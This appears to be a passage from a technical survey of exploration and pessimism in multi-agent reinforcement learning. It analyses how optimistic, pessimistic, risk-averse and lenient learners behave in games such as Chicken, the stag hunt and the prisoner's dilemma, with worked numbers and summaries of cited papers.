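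Another remedy for such cycling is *optimistic gradient descent/ascent*, which has little in common with optimism about uncertain actions. An ordinary gradient method moves each strategy in the direction that would have improved the last payoff. The optimistic version also predicts the next gradient, usually by assuming that it will resemble the last one, and steps along

2 × (latest gradient) − (previous gradient)

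If the gradient has just risen from 0.2 to 0.5, the step uses 0.8. The method adds no bonus for actions with little data. *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* (2025) uses "optimistic" in the same sense and studies a related method for zero-sum games.

### Bounds on pairs of moves

Upper confidence bounds become useful again if the agent can see the opponent's moves. It can then estimate a payoff for each pair of moves, and these payoffs stay the same even if the opponent changes strategy. A zero-sum version of UCB fills the payoff table with upper bounds and plays the equilibrium strategy of that table.

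The two-case argument also applies here in a new form. In any round, the agent's expected payoff falls short of the game's true value by at most the expected overestimate for the pair of moves played. This shortfall is small if the pair is well known, and otherwise the agent learns about the pair. Zhang (2026) stresses in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* that the opponent can withhold information by avoiding a move. But while the opponent avoids that move, an overestimate for it does not add to the agent's shortfall.

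This method's regret, measured against the game's value, grows at most in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Earlier work that Zhang cites showed that the regret can be that large even in games with two actions a side. Zhang's algorithm assigns the highest possible payoff only to pairs it has rarely seen. Otherwise, it uses averages and adjusts its strategy to the moves the opponent favours. This algorithm's regret grows at most in proportion to (ln T)². After a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and (ln T)² is about 190, though each bound also contains a constant that depends on the game. If the agent cannot see the opponent's moves, no algorithm can avoid regret of order √T in every game.

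A learner can also limit its risk while exploring. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) describes an algorithm whose total expected loss relative to an equilibrium strategy stays below a constant if the equilibrium strategy plays every action often enough. The algorithm can still learn to exploit a weak opponent.

### Exploring where no opponent would go

Many competitive tasks have several states, and the players can learn about a state only by reaching it. Bai and Jin's 2020 algorithm for such games controls both players during training. It keeps an upper and a lower bound on the first player's return from each pair of moves. The first player acts on the upper bound and the second on the lower bound, which is the optimistic one for the second player.

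Loftin, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this approach. Both players can expect to win from the same unexplored state, so they cooperate to reach it, even though they can't both win a zero-sum game.

Their simplest example is a zero-sum version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 0.5. Suppose the players have tried every pair of moves except mutual cooperation. Bai and Jin's algorithm assumes that mutual cooperation would give each player 1, so it may try that next. But the two payoffs must add up to zero, so whatever they are, at least one player would get less than 0.5 and would rather defect. Mutual cooperation therefore cannot be an equilibrium, and the players do not need to test it.

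In a larger example, the first player chooses among several hard tasks. Solving one of them, the target, wins the game. In the others, the decoys, the second player can immediately end the game in a tie. A sensible opponent would always do this if the first player could solve the task, so solving a decoy is useless. But until the players have solved a decoy, the optimistic algorithm assumes that both would gain from completing it, so the second player lets the first continue.

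Loftin and colleagues' alternative, Strategic ULCB, makes each player optimistic about its own payoffs without assuming that the opponent will cooperate. The first player treats the upper bounds as the payoffs of a zero-sum game and calculates the best result it could guarantee. By this calculation, a decoy can bring at most a tie, while the target might still bring a win.

The experiments used games with 10, 30 and 50 decoys. The number of samples the optimistic algorithms needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of decoys, while the strategic versions were barely affected. Even with 50 decoys, the strategic versions learned faster than the optimistic ones with 10. They were also faster in randomly generated games with no deliberate decoys, so their advantage does not depend entirely on games designed to show it.

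As with high starting values in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, optimism here led to cooperation, but between opponents who should have competed.

### Sampling a plausible game

*Posterior sampling*, also called Thompson sampling, acts on a randomly chosen plausible value instead of the highest one. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the games it might be playing, draws one game from it, and plays an equilibrium of that game. Martin and Sandholm compared exploration rules for training in which one program controls both players and the rewards earned do not count. Thompson sampling and Bayes-UCB, which uses a high quantile of the agent's beliefs as its upper bound, consistently did best.

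In *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Abe, Ariu and Wang (2026) also let one learner control both sides. They added up, over T rounds, how much the two players together could have gained by switching to their best replies. If the game has a single equilibrium, this total grows in proportion to √T when the equilibrium is mixed, and at most in proportion to ln T when each player always makes the same move at equilibrium. In matching pennies, with payoff noise of standard deviation 1, their formula gives about 4.5√T, or 450 after 10,000 rounds.

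Results against an opponent the learner does not control are mixed. Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar (2021), in *Learning Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Posterior Sampling*, proved that regret grows roughly as √T in games that never end, while the best earlier bound, for an optimistic algorithm, grew as T^(2/3). They had to assume that the opponent cannot trap the agent in a bad state, since an agent still exploring might not learn to avoid the trap in time. Yueh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games*, proved a similar result for games with fixed-length episodes.

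However, Abe and colleagues cite earlier work in which Thompson sampling keeps losing at a constant rate because the opponent's play prevents it from learning the payoffs. The argument that optimistic agents avoid this problem does not apply to Thompson sampling, because a sampled payoff can be too low as well as too high. Yueh and colleagues' guarantee does not rule out such cases, because it holds on average over the games the agent considers possible and assumes that the opponent relies only on what both players have observed. In their simulated chase on a small grid, the agent's regret was highest against an opponent that already knew the game.

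### Learning by fighting

In the games above, exploring mainly lost the agent time or lowered its score. *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game* (Hall, Porter and Dawkins, 2019) studied animals that can learn their relative strength only by fighting. Two animals meet repeatedly over a resource worth 1. Two Doves share it equally, and a Hawk takes all of it from a Dove. If both play Hawk, they fight. The winner gets 0.9 and the loser gets −0.2, −0.6 or −1.2, depending on the version of the game.

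Each animal's chance of winning is fixed but unknown, and at first the animal considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Under one of the rules that Hall and colleagues tested, it plays Hawk until the 95% quantile of its estimated winning chance falls below a threshold, which means it is 95% sure that constant aggression is a mistake. This quantile is an upper confidence bound on the chance of winning, and the two-case argument holds because every fight gives evidence about a fixed quantity.

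| Payoff for losing | Threshold | Losses in a row before the animal stops |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.64 | 2 |
| −0.6 | 0.60 | 3 |
| −1.2 | 0.50 | 4 |

Surprisingly, animals tolerate more losses when losing does more harm. If losing does little harm, even the weaker animal can credibly threaten to fight back, so animals of similar strength do better to share. But the weaker animal yields completely when losing does a lot of harm, so an animal that is even slightly stronger should keep playing Hawk.

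Hall and colleagues ran tournaments between many strategies. The most successful learners fought for a limited time, then settled into a stable relationship without fights. The rules based on the 90% and 95% quantiles resisted invasion by other strategies at all three penalties for losing. A 98% rule did less well when the penalty was 1.2, and learners that gave up too easily also did worse. Some optimism helps because without it a strong animal might yield for good after an unlucky first fight, as in the hot stove effect.

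Now suppose that both animals use the 95% rule and that the penalty for losing is 1.2. The table shows how many pairs have stopped fighting after a given number of fights.

| Fights so far | Evenly matched pairs | Pairs where the stronger animal wins 80% of fights |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13% | 41% |
| 10 | 22% | 74% |
| 20 | 33% | 95% |

A fight gives the two animals a total of −0.3, whereas sharing or one animal yielding would give them 1, so each fight leaves the pair 1.3 worse off. In an evenly matched pair, each animal loses 0.65 per fight compared with sharing, so the two thirds of pairs that are still fighting after 20 rounds have lost 13 per animal. In the unequal pair, the stronger animal averages 0.48 per fight and the weaker −0.78, whereas they would get 1 and 0 if the weaker yielded.

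The fights do make the outcome more accurate. If each animal instead yielded as soon as its average estimate fell below one half, the loser of the first fight would yield, and the stronger animal would end up subordinate 20% of the time. With the 95% rule, this happens in about 0.2% of pairs. But an unequal pair then fights about nine times on average instead of once, and loses about 11 from fighting instead of 1.3. The extra accuracy benefits only the stronger animal, not the pair as a whole, because the resource is worth 1 whichever animal takes it.

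Correcting maximization bias would not prevent these fights, because each animal draws the right conclusions from its fights and then deliberately acts on a favourable estimate that is still plausible.

Exploration can also change how the opponent behaves later, which an uncertainty bonus does not account for. Hall and colleagues considered a population of grim trigger players, which share until they are attacked. A newcomer that starts fights to learn its own strength does very badly against them. Even a strong newcomer would probably have earned more by never testing its strength.

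## Pessimism about one's own estimates

A pessimistic agent lowers its value estimates for actions it knows little about, while an optimistic agent raises them. Pessimism makes most sense for an agent that learns from fixed records, because it cannot try an action again to check whether its estimate was too high by chance. Pessimism can reduce conflict if the records contain few fights, because the agent then lowers its estimate for fighting. If the records contain little besides fighting, it lowers its estimate for restraint instead.

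### Lower confidence bounds

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compare rules that pick the action a with the highest value of

(average payoff of a) + c / √n(a)

where n(a) is the number of times the records contain a. A positive c makes the rule optimistic, and c = 0 gives a plain comparison of averages. A negative c makes it pessimistic, and the result is a *lower confidence bound*, a value that the action's true average probably exceeds. The penalty is the usual exploration bonus with its sign flipped, as Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) point out in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*

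Pessimism deliberately makes estimates too low, rather than removing a bias. In the earlier example, the agent has tried one of two equally good actions once and the other 25 times. Both averages are unbiased, and each action has the higher average half the time. With a penalty of 1/√n, the agent subtracts 1 from the first average and 0.2 from the second, so it picks the less familiar action only 22% of the time. Double Q-learning has no such preference for familiar actions, although taking the smaller of two critics' values does penalize uncertainty.

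Penalties backed by a proof can be severe. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies games with payoffs between −1 and 1. With 100 combinations of situation and moves, and 95% confidence that all the bounds hold, its penalty is about 4.2/√n, where n is the number of times a combination has been tried. A combination tried four times then gets the lowest possible value, −1, even if its payoff was 1 every time.

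### Why fixed records justify it

*Offline* reinforcement learning uses only previously collected data. Suppose the records contain 100 tries of an action worth 1, and one try each of 20 actions worth 0, all with a payoff standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 20 single payoffs averages 1.87. An agent that picks the highest average therefore takes a worthless action about 97% of the time, and it cannot discover the mistake before acting. If it first subtracts a penalty of 2/√n from each average, where n is the number of tries, it takes a worthless action only about 5% of the time. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) gives a more extreme example, in which picking the highest average almost never finds the best action.

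If each action's true value is within its penalty of its average, the pessimistic choice loses at most twice the best action's penalty. The chosen action is worth at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as the best action's lower bound. The best action's lower bound is at most twice its penalty below its true value. The agent therefore needs good data only on the best action. Jin and colleagues proved a similar result for tasks with several steps, where the loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path.

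This guarantee helps little if the records contain only bad actions. A pessimistic agent then picks a familiar bad action, while an optimistic one would pick something untried and do better. Xiao and colleagues proved that pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules all have nearly the best possible worst-case loss, if c is not too large. They also compared the rules when a random subset of actions has plentiful data and the others have one try each. With ten actions, five of them well tested, pessimism has a better performance bound than optimism in at least 99.6% of cases. With two actions, that minimum drops to half, and in simulations each rule did better half the time. Chicken and the stag hunt have two actions, so there is no general reason to expect pessimism to choose better in them.

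### Conservative Q-learning

Counting tries is impractical when a neural network estimates values for states it has never seen. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead train the network to minimize

w · { average Q(s, a) over actions drawn from μ − average Q(s, a) over recorded actions } + ½ · average of { Q(s, a) − target }²

Here μ is a distribution over actions that usually favours those with high estimates, and w sets how strong the pessimism is. The first average lowers the values of actions the agent is inclined to take, while the second, which has a minus sign, raises the values of actions in the records. The squared term keeps each recorded action's value close to its usual target. If an action has a high estimate but never appears in the records, only the first average acts on it directly, so its value falls.

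With a table instead of a network, and with μ fixed, the loss is lowest when

Q(s, a) = target − w · { μ(a)/β(a) − 1 }

where β(a) is the action's share of the records in that state. Suppose 90% of the recorded moves are Dove and 10% are Hawk, and μ gives each a probability of one half. Hawk's value falls by 4w and Dove's rises by 0.44w. If the records were 90% Hawk, Dove's value would fall by 4w.

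Some individual values can therefore be too high. Kumar and colleagues guarantee only that the average value of the policy's actions is not too high when w is large enough. The penalty depends on an action's share of the records, not its count, so ten times as much data with the same shares does not change the penalty unless the designer lowers w. The w needed for the guarantee shrinks as data accumulate, however. In tests on simulated robots and other tasks, the method often achieved two to five times the return of earlier offline methods.

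### How far predicted gains can exceed real ones

The same problem arises when people use a predictive model to choose a policy and then report the gain that the model predicts. The optimization favours policies whose benefits the model overestimates, an effect known as the *winner's curse*. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) identifies 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model, optimized a decision with it and reported an improvement. All but two relied on a model's predictions to measure the improvement, and 35 used the same model that was used to choose the policy.

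A simulation assigned refugees to 43 American locations. Employment depended on the person and on the location, but not on how well the two matched, so no assignment that filled every location could raise the expected employment rate. After training on 33,000 simulated refugees, one widely used type of model still predicted employment gains of around 60%. Published studies of refugee matching had reported gains of 22% to 75%.

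Evaluating the policy with a second model, trained on separate data, does not always help. In one example, the outcome rises steadily from 0 to 1 as a treatment increases from 0 to 0.9, then drops to 0 at full strength. A straight line through the origin fits this well on average, with a typical error of 0.18. But a policy based on it would choose full strength, where the line predicts an outcome of 0.95 and the true outcome is 0. A second straight line fitted to new data would make the same mistake.

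The published gains could still be real despite the simulation. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, rechecked an influential 2018 study using the outcomes of refugees who happened to go to the recommended location. The original model predicted that employment would rise by 13.2 percentage points, from 33.7%. Three other estimates gave 9.6, 10.8 and 14.2 points, although two of their 95% confidence intervals included zero. Bansak and colleagues suggest that their models pulled extreme predictions toward the average, which would have offset the winner's curse.

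Another remedy is to choose a policy whose gain a later test is likely to confirm. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) showed that the policy with the most certain gain stays close to the one that produced the records. In a conflict, the chosen policy could therefore stay close to a peaceful policy or a violent one.

### Peaceful records and violent records

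Suppose an agent learns Chicken from records of an opponent who fights in 60% of rounds. Dove's true value is then 1.8 and Hawk's is 1.6. The penalty is 2/√n. The table shows two possible sets of records. In each, the rarely tried action averages 2, which is slightly above its true value by chance.

| Records | Action | Tries | Average | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly peaceful | Dove | 100 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
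| | Hawk | 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mostly fights | Dove | 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| | Hawk | 100 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

Holding back is the right choice with both sets of records. An agent that compares averages would fight with the peaceful records and hold back with the violent ones, while the pessimistic agent does the opposite. If both players learn from violent records like these, they fight in every round and get 0. Even if Dove's average stayed at its true value of 1.8, the pessimistic agent wouldn't choose Dove until the records included more than 25 tries of it.

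A designer could also scale the penalty to the spread of each action's payoffs. Hawk's penalty would then be twice Dove's when both have been tried equally often, which favours the peaceful choice in Chicken. In the stag hunt, however, the penalty would apply only to hunting stag, the cooperative choice. Unlike risk aversion, the penalty disappears as data accumulate.

*Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Wellman, 2026) tested pessimism in a bargaining game. Two players take turns proposing how to divide some items, and both get nothing if they fail to agree in time. The learner trains several models of the game on recorded play and penalizes strategies whose predicted rewards vary across the models. The paper measured regret, meaning how much a player could gain by switching to a better strategy. With 1,000 records of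 random play, regret averaged 2.40 with pessimism and 3.74 without it. With 1,000 records of skilled play, it averaged 1.10 with pessimism and 1.19 without it, a difference too small to be conclusive.

Too much pessimism worsened performance. In the tuning runs, raising the penalty weight from 4 to 6 increased regret from 2.12 to 3.75, apparently because the learner no longer found valuable strategies. Regret does not measure how often negotiations failed, so it is unclear from the experiment whether pessimism made agreement more likely.

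Imitating the recorded players also worked badly when the records came from several equilibria. Chicken shows how this can happen. Suppose the first player fights (Hawk) and the second yields (Dove) in 50 recorded rounds, and they swap roles in another 50. The recorded players never clash, but two new agents that independently copy them will each fight half the time and clash in a quarter of rounds. Pessimistic agents that count only their own moves do even worse. For each agent, Hawk averages 4 and Dove averages 1, with 50 tries of each. Equal counts give equal penalties, so both agents always fight. They would notice that the records contain no case of Hawk against Hawk only if they counted each pair of moves separately.

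### Data on the opponent's deviations

A strategy's value in a zero-sum game is its result against the opponent's best reply, so records of both sides playing well are not enough to find an equilibrium. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) shows this with an example in which the records contain the agent's payoff for three of the four pairs of moves.

| | Opponent's first move | Opponent's second move |
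|---|---|---|
| Agent's first move | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Agent's second move | no data | 0.75 |

In equilibrium, both players play their first move if the missing payoff is 0 and their second if it is 1. The records are the same in either case, so more of them would not help determine the payoff. A pessimistic agent would assume 0 and play its first move, which guarantees 0.25, but if the payoff is 1, it could have guaranteed 0.75.

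Cui and Du call the condition that rules out such cases *unilateral concentration*, also known as unilateral coverage. The records must contain the equilibrium strategies and every combination in which only one player departs from its equilibrium strategy. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) describes these combinations as a cross in the payoff table, centred on the equilibrium. If each side has ten moves and plays a single move at equilibrium, the cross contains 19 of the 100 cells. It covers the whole table when the equilibrium mixes all the moves, as in matching pennies.

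Cui and Du proved that a pessimistic method can find an equilibrium under this condition, and that no weaker condition is enough in every game. Some games do allow a weaker one. The requirement does not come from pessimism itself, since *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) needs the same coverage for a method without a penalty.

It is also hard to check whether records meet the condition. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) calls the assumption circular, because one has to know the equilibrium to tell whether the data are sufficient to find it. Liu and colleagues showed that in games such as auctions, where each player knows something the other does not, hiding this information can make the same records much more or much less adequate, because it changes the equilibrium.

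### When a pessimistic agent gathers its own data

An agent that can try actions has less reason to be pessimistic, and pessimism can stop it from learning that cooperation has a higher expected payoff. Suppose an agent in the stag hunt has hunted hare 100 times, always for a payoff of 2. Its partner hunts stag 80% of the time, so hunting stag has an expected payoff of 3.2. If the agent subtracts a penalty of 2/√n from its estimate for an action it has tried n times, hare's lower bound is 1.8. The agent now tries hunting stag, and continues only while stag's lower bound is higher than hare's.

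If any of the first three stag hunts fails, stag's lower bound drops below 1.8. The agent then returns to hare and never hunts stag again, because more hare hunts only raise hare's lower bound. The agent gives up on stag within three hunts 49% of the time. An agent that compared plain averages, and hunted stag when they were equal, would give up only 25% of the time, however long it continued. Pessimism therefore strengthens the hot stove effect. If the partner is also learning, it may give up on stag too after being left to hunt alone.

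Low starting values can have the same effect without any penalty. In an example from *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020), one action gives a reward of 0.1 and another gives 1, and both estimates start at 0. Half of greedy learners take the worse action first and then never try the better one. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (2019) describes a similar problem, "pessimistic underexploration", in TD3 and soft actor-critic, which use a lower estimate of action values to guide the policy that collects their data.

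Many agents learn first from records and then from experience. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) finds that neither optimism nor pessimism is best in all such cases, and proposes an algorithm that balances the two. A mentor can also supply the missing experience. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) proves that a pessimistic agent with a mentor eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. In the stag hunt, a mentor who hunts stag could show the agent that cooperation earns more reward, but if the mentor always hunts hare, an agent that does the same already meets the guarantee.

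## Pessimism about what other agents will do

An agent with accurate value estimates can still be cautious about other agents. It may dislike payoffs that vary with their moves, or assume that they will make whichever move hurts it most. Either attitude makes the agent more peaceful in Chicken, where fighting is the riskier action, but makes cooperation harder in the stag hunt, where cooperating is the riskier action.

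### Three reasons to mark down an action

Suppose an agent has hunted stag 25 times and its partner joined in 20 times, so its average reward for hunting stag is 3.2. Hunting hare always gives a reward of 2. The table shows three ways a cautious agent might lower its estimated value of hunting stag, and the results if the partner keeps joining in 80% of the time.

| Caution | Adjustment | Value of stag after 25 hunts | Value of stag after 10,000 hunts |
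|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the estimate | Subtract 2/√n after n hunts | 2.80 | 3.18 |
| Risk aversion | Subtract 0.2 standard deviations of the payoff | 2.88 | 2.88 |
| Expecting the worst | Use the lowest payoff the partner could cause | 0 | 0 |

The pessimism discussed so far comes from doubt about an estimate, and it fades as data accumulate. Risk aversion does not fade, because the partner still misses a fifth of the hunts, but it would have no effect if the partner always joined. An agent that expects the worst ignores the partner's record, and it is the only one of the three agents that would hunt hare in this example.

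### Expecting the worst

The *maximin* rule picks the action, or the random mixture of actions, with the highest guaranteed average payoff. In Chicken, the lowest payoff is 0 for Hawk and 1 for Dove, so the rule picks Dove. In the stag hunt, the lowest payoff is 0 for stag and 2 for hare, so the rule picks hare. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so the rule picks defecting. Mixing the actions does not raise the guarantee in any of these games.

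Minimax Q-learning, described earlier, applies this rule in every state. It values a state s at

max over π of { min over o of Σ π(a) · Q(s, a, o) }

where π(a) is the agent's probability of taking action a, o is the opponent's move, and the sum runs over the agent's actions. Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested the method in a simple football game on a grid of 20 squares. After training several players, he froze each one and trained a new challenger to beat it. The two minimax players won 35% and 37.5% of their games against their challengers, while the two ordinary Q-learners won none. Much of this difference came from randomizing. An ordinary Q-learner always makes the same move in the same situation, so a challenger can learn to block it.

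The caution also made games longer. An ordinary Q-learner trained against an opponent that moved at random finished 11,300 games against it in 100,000 steps and won 99.4% of them. A minimax player with the same training won 99.3% of its games but finished only 6,500.

In football, the opponent wants the agent to lose. *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (Littman, 2001) extended the method to games in which the players' interests can overlap. The designer tells the agent whether to treat the other player as a friend or a foe. The agent uses maximin against a foe, but with a friend it uses the highest value among all pairs of moves, as if the other player would always make the move that suits the agent best. The table shows what happens in a single round if both players use the same rule and know the payoffs.

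| Game | Both expect a friend | Both expect a foe |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Each expects 4, plays Hawk and gets 0 | Each expects 1, plays Dove and gets 3 |
| Stag hunt | Each expects 4, hunts stag and gets 4 | Each expects 2, hunts hare and gets 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each expects 4, defects and gets 1 | Each expects 1, defects and gets 1 |

Expecting a friend leads to a fight in Chicken because each player counts on the other to yield. If both players expect a foe, they both play Dove and earn more than they expected, but this outcome is unstable. A player that starts learning from experience will find that Hawk earns 4 against an opponent that always plays Dove. The opponent then gets only its guaranteed 1, though there is still no fight.

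In these games, maximin leads to the uncooperative action whenever the quantity that Leibo and colleagues call "fear" is positive. It is positive in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, but not in Chicken.

This matters if the stag hunt stands for an arms race, where hunting stag means staying unarmed and hunting hare means arming or striking first. Two unarmed countries get 4 each, but a country that stays unarmed while its rival arms gets 0. A country that expects the worst will arm, and if both arm, each gets 2. Neither country gains by attacking an unarmed neighbour, so the conflict comes entirely from their pessimism about each other.

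Pessimism can also prevent cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The worst possible opponent always defects, so a maximin player always defects too. With a discount factor of 0.6, this guarantees a return of 2.5. Against a grim trigger player, always defecting would earn 5.5 and cooperating would earn 7.5.

An agent can keep most of the maximin guarantee without always planning for the worst case. Crandall and Goodrich (2010) designed a learner called M-Qubed that balances best-reply, optimistic and cautious tendencies. They proved that it is secure in all two-player matrix games, which roughly means that its average payoff does not end up much below that guarantee. In simulations, two copies of M-Qubed also learned to cooperate in many repeated games.

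### Treating bad outcomes as mistakes

Some learners designed for teams do the opposite and give less weight to bad outcomes, on the assumption that a teammate's mistake caused them. In *Hysteretic Q-Learning*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat address the problem that a robot can be penalized for a teammate's bad choice even when its own choice was right. Their learner uses a higher learning rate when an outcome is better than expected and a lower one when it is worse.

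In the climbing game, two teammates share every reward. The best result requires both to choose the same risky action, and a mismatch can bring a severe penalty. A safer action avoids the penalty but earns less. Using hysteretic Q-learning, with a learning rate of 0.1 for outcomes better than expected and 0.01 for worse ones, the team settled on the best pair of actions in 99.5% of runs, compared with 12.1% for ordinary Q-learning.

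A learner that ignored bad results completely was less reliable. It found the best pair of actions in 95.8% of runs of the climbing game. In another game, with two equally good pairs and a penalty for mixing them, it succeeded in only 50.6% of runs because neither player learned to avoid a mismatch. The hysteretic learner succeeded in 99.8%.

*Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) instead changes how forgiving the learner is over time. In its three-action example, both teammates receive the payoff shown.

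| | Partner plays a | Partner plays b | Partner plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays a | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent plays b | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Agent plays c | 0 | 6 | 7 |

If the partner chooses at random, action a earns 3.3 on average, b earns 3.7 and c earns 4.3. Two learners that judge actions by their average reward while both are still exploring therefore tend to settle on c, although they would earn more if both played a. Wei and Luke's *lenient* learner starts by judging each action mainly by its best results, which favours a, and gradually shifts to averages. The shift is necessary because, when rewards are random, judging actions by their best results would overvalue the noisiest ones.

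A third approach uses optimism only for exploration. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a team game in which the best pair of actions gives a reward of 8, but a mismatch involving either of them gives −12. The standard team method QMIX valued the best pair at −7.76 because its training data contained so many mismatches. The proposed method adds a separate set of estimates that can only increase. Agents use these to choose actions when they explore, while their ordinary estimates still count the bad outcomes.

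All these methods assume that the players share a goal. In the stag hunt, a hysteretic learner's value for stag settles, on average, where the upward and downward corrections balance. If the partner hunts stag with probability q, this happens at the value Q for which

0.1 · q · (4 − Q) = 0.01 · (1 − q) · Q

The learner then prefers stag whenever its partner hunts stag more than 9% of the time. This makes it easy for two such learners to start cooperating. But with a partner who hunts stag 20% of the time, the learner would keep hunting stag and earn 0.8 on average, when hunting hare would earn 2.

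The effect is worse in Chicken. With the same learning rates, an agent values Hawk at least as highly as Dove until the other player plays Hawk in 91% of rounds. If both players learn this way and reach the mixed equilibrium, 83% of rounds end in a fight instead of 25%. A rival who plays Hawk has usually not made a mistake, so an agent that dismisses the resulting losses keeps fighting.

Even in teams, how well lenient learners do depends on their partners. Wei and Luke cite a study in which lenient learners easily found the best equilibrium when paired with copies of themselves but had difficulty with other algorithms. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2018) warn in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that fixing one coordination problem often leaves learners vulnerable to others.

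### Risk aversion in Chicken and the stag hunt

A risk-averse agent takes account of how the other player actually behaves, but prefers actions whose payoffs depend less on that behaviour. Suppose each player in Chicken subtracts k standard deviations of an action's payoff from its average. If the other player fights with probability p, Hawk and Dove look equally good when

4 − 4p − 4k√(p(1 − p)) = 3 − 2p − 2k√(p(1 − p))

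With k = 0.2, this gives p = 0.40 instead of 0.50. The chance of a clash in the mixed equilibrium falls from 0.25 to 0.16, and each player's average payoff rises from 2 to 2.27. Overvaluing Hawk makes clashes more likely and lowers the average payoff.

In the stag hunt, if the partner hunts stag with probability q, stag and hare look equally good when

4q − 4k√(q(1 − q)) = 2

With k = 0.2, the agent hunts stag only if it expects its partner to do so at least 60% of the time, rather than 50%. Overvaluing stag by 0.4 lowered this threshold by 10 percentage points.

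| Penalty in standard deviations | Chance of a clash in Chicken | Trust needed to hunt stag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.85 |

A penalty strong enough to almost eliminate fights in Chicken therefore also makes it very hard for cooperation to start in the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two actions have equal standard deviations, so the penalty cancels out and the agent still defects. More generally, risk aversion favours the cooperative action when greed is larger than fear, and the uncooperative action when fear is larger.

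The reduction in fights depends on the players being unpredictable. Suppose a pair in Chicken has settled into roles, and the player who yields explores with ε = 0.1. The other player then earns 3.8 on average from Hawk, with a standard deviation of 0.87, and would earn 2.9 from Dove, with a standard deviation of 0.44. That player would switch to Dove only if it penalized each action's value by more than two standard deviations. Risk aversion should therefore matter more when strangers meet than when two agents know each other well.

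### The Price of Paranoia

*The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) studies how learners lose cooperation after they have found it. When one agent explores, this looks like a defection to its partner. If the partner reacts quickly, it may stop cooperating too, and both can end up hunting hare. Ganguly and colleagues argue that risk aversion makes the problem worse, though it might seem a sensible protection against an unpredictable partner.

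The argument follows from the same calculation as above. Let hunting stag pay c if the partner joins in and s if not, let hare pay h, and let Δ = c − s. An agent that considers only averages needs a trust level of p* = (h − s)/Δ. The standard deviation of stag's payoff is Δ√(q(1 − q)), so with a penalty of β standard deviations, the agent is indifferent when

q − β√(q(1 − q)) = p*

For a small β, the trust needed is therefore about p* + β√(p*(1 − p*)), which is higher than p* for any positive β. With payoffs of 4, 2 and 0 and β = 0.2, this gives 0.60.

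The formula printed in the paper also divides the last term by Δ, which would give 0.525. That cannot be correct, because converting all the payoffs from dollars to cents would then change the trust needed without changing the choice. The error makes the effect look smaller than it is but does not change its direction.

The result also does not extend to every game with a risk of conflict. In the usual version of Chicken, the same penalty reduces fighting. The game the paper calls Chicken has the payoffs of a stag hunt, with a safe action that always gives a reward of 2.

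Ganguly and colleagues propose to keep the agent's objective unchanged and make its learning more cautious instead. Their agent uses a policy gradient. After each round, it compares its reward with an average of past rewards, and makes its last action more likely if the reward was higher and less likely if it was lower. When the last action was stag, their method multiplies the size of this change by

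1 / { 1 + β · f(1 − f) }

where f is a running estimate of how often the partner hunts stag. With β = 1 and a partner who hunts stag half the time, the agent makes only 80% of the usual change. Changes after hunting hare keep their full size.

The paper presents a theorem that this damping lowers the trust needed to cooperate, but under the update rule, the effect depends on the average of past rewards. Suppose the partner becomes less reliable after a long period of cooperation, while the average is still 4. With a damping factor of 0.8, the agent keeps moving toward stag as long as stag earns more than 1.5 on average, instead of 2, so the trust needed drops from 0.50 to about 0.38. If the average matches what the agent currently earns, damping changes the speed of learning but not its direction, and the trust needed stays at 0.50. If the average has fallen below 2 after a bad period, damping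 raises the trust needed. The method should therefore help agents keep cooperating through a short disturbance, but could slow their recovery after a long one.

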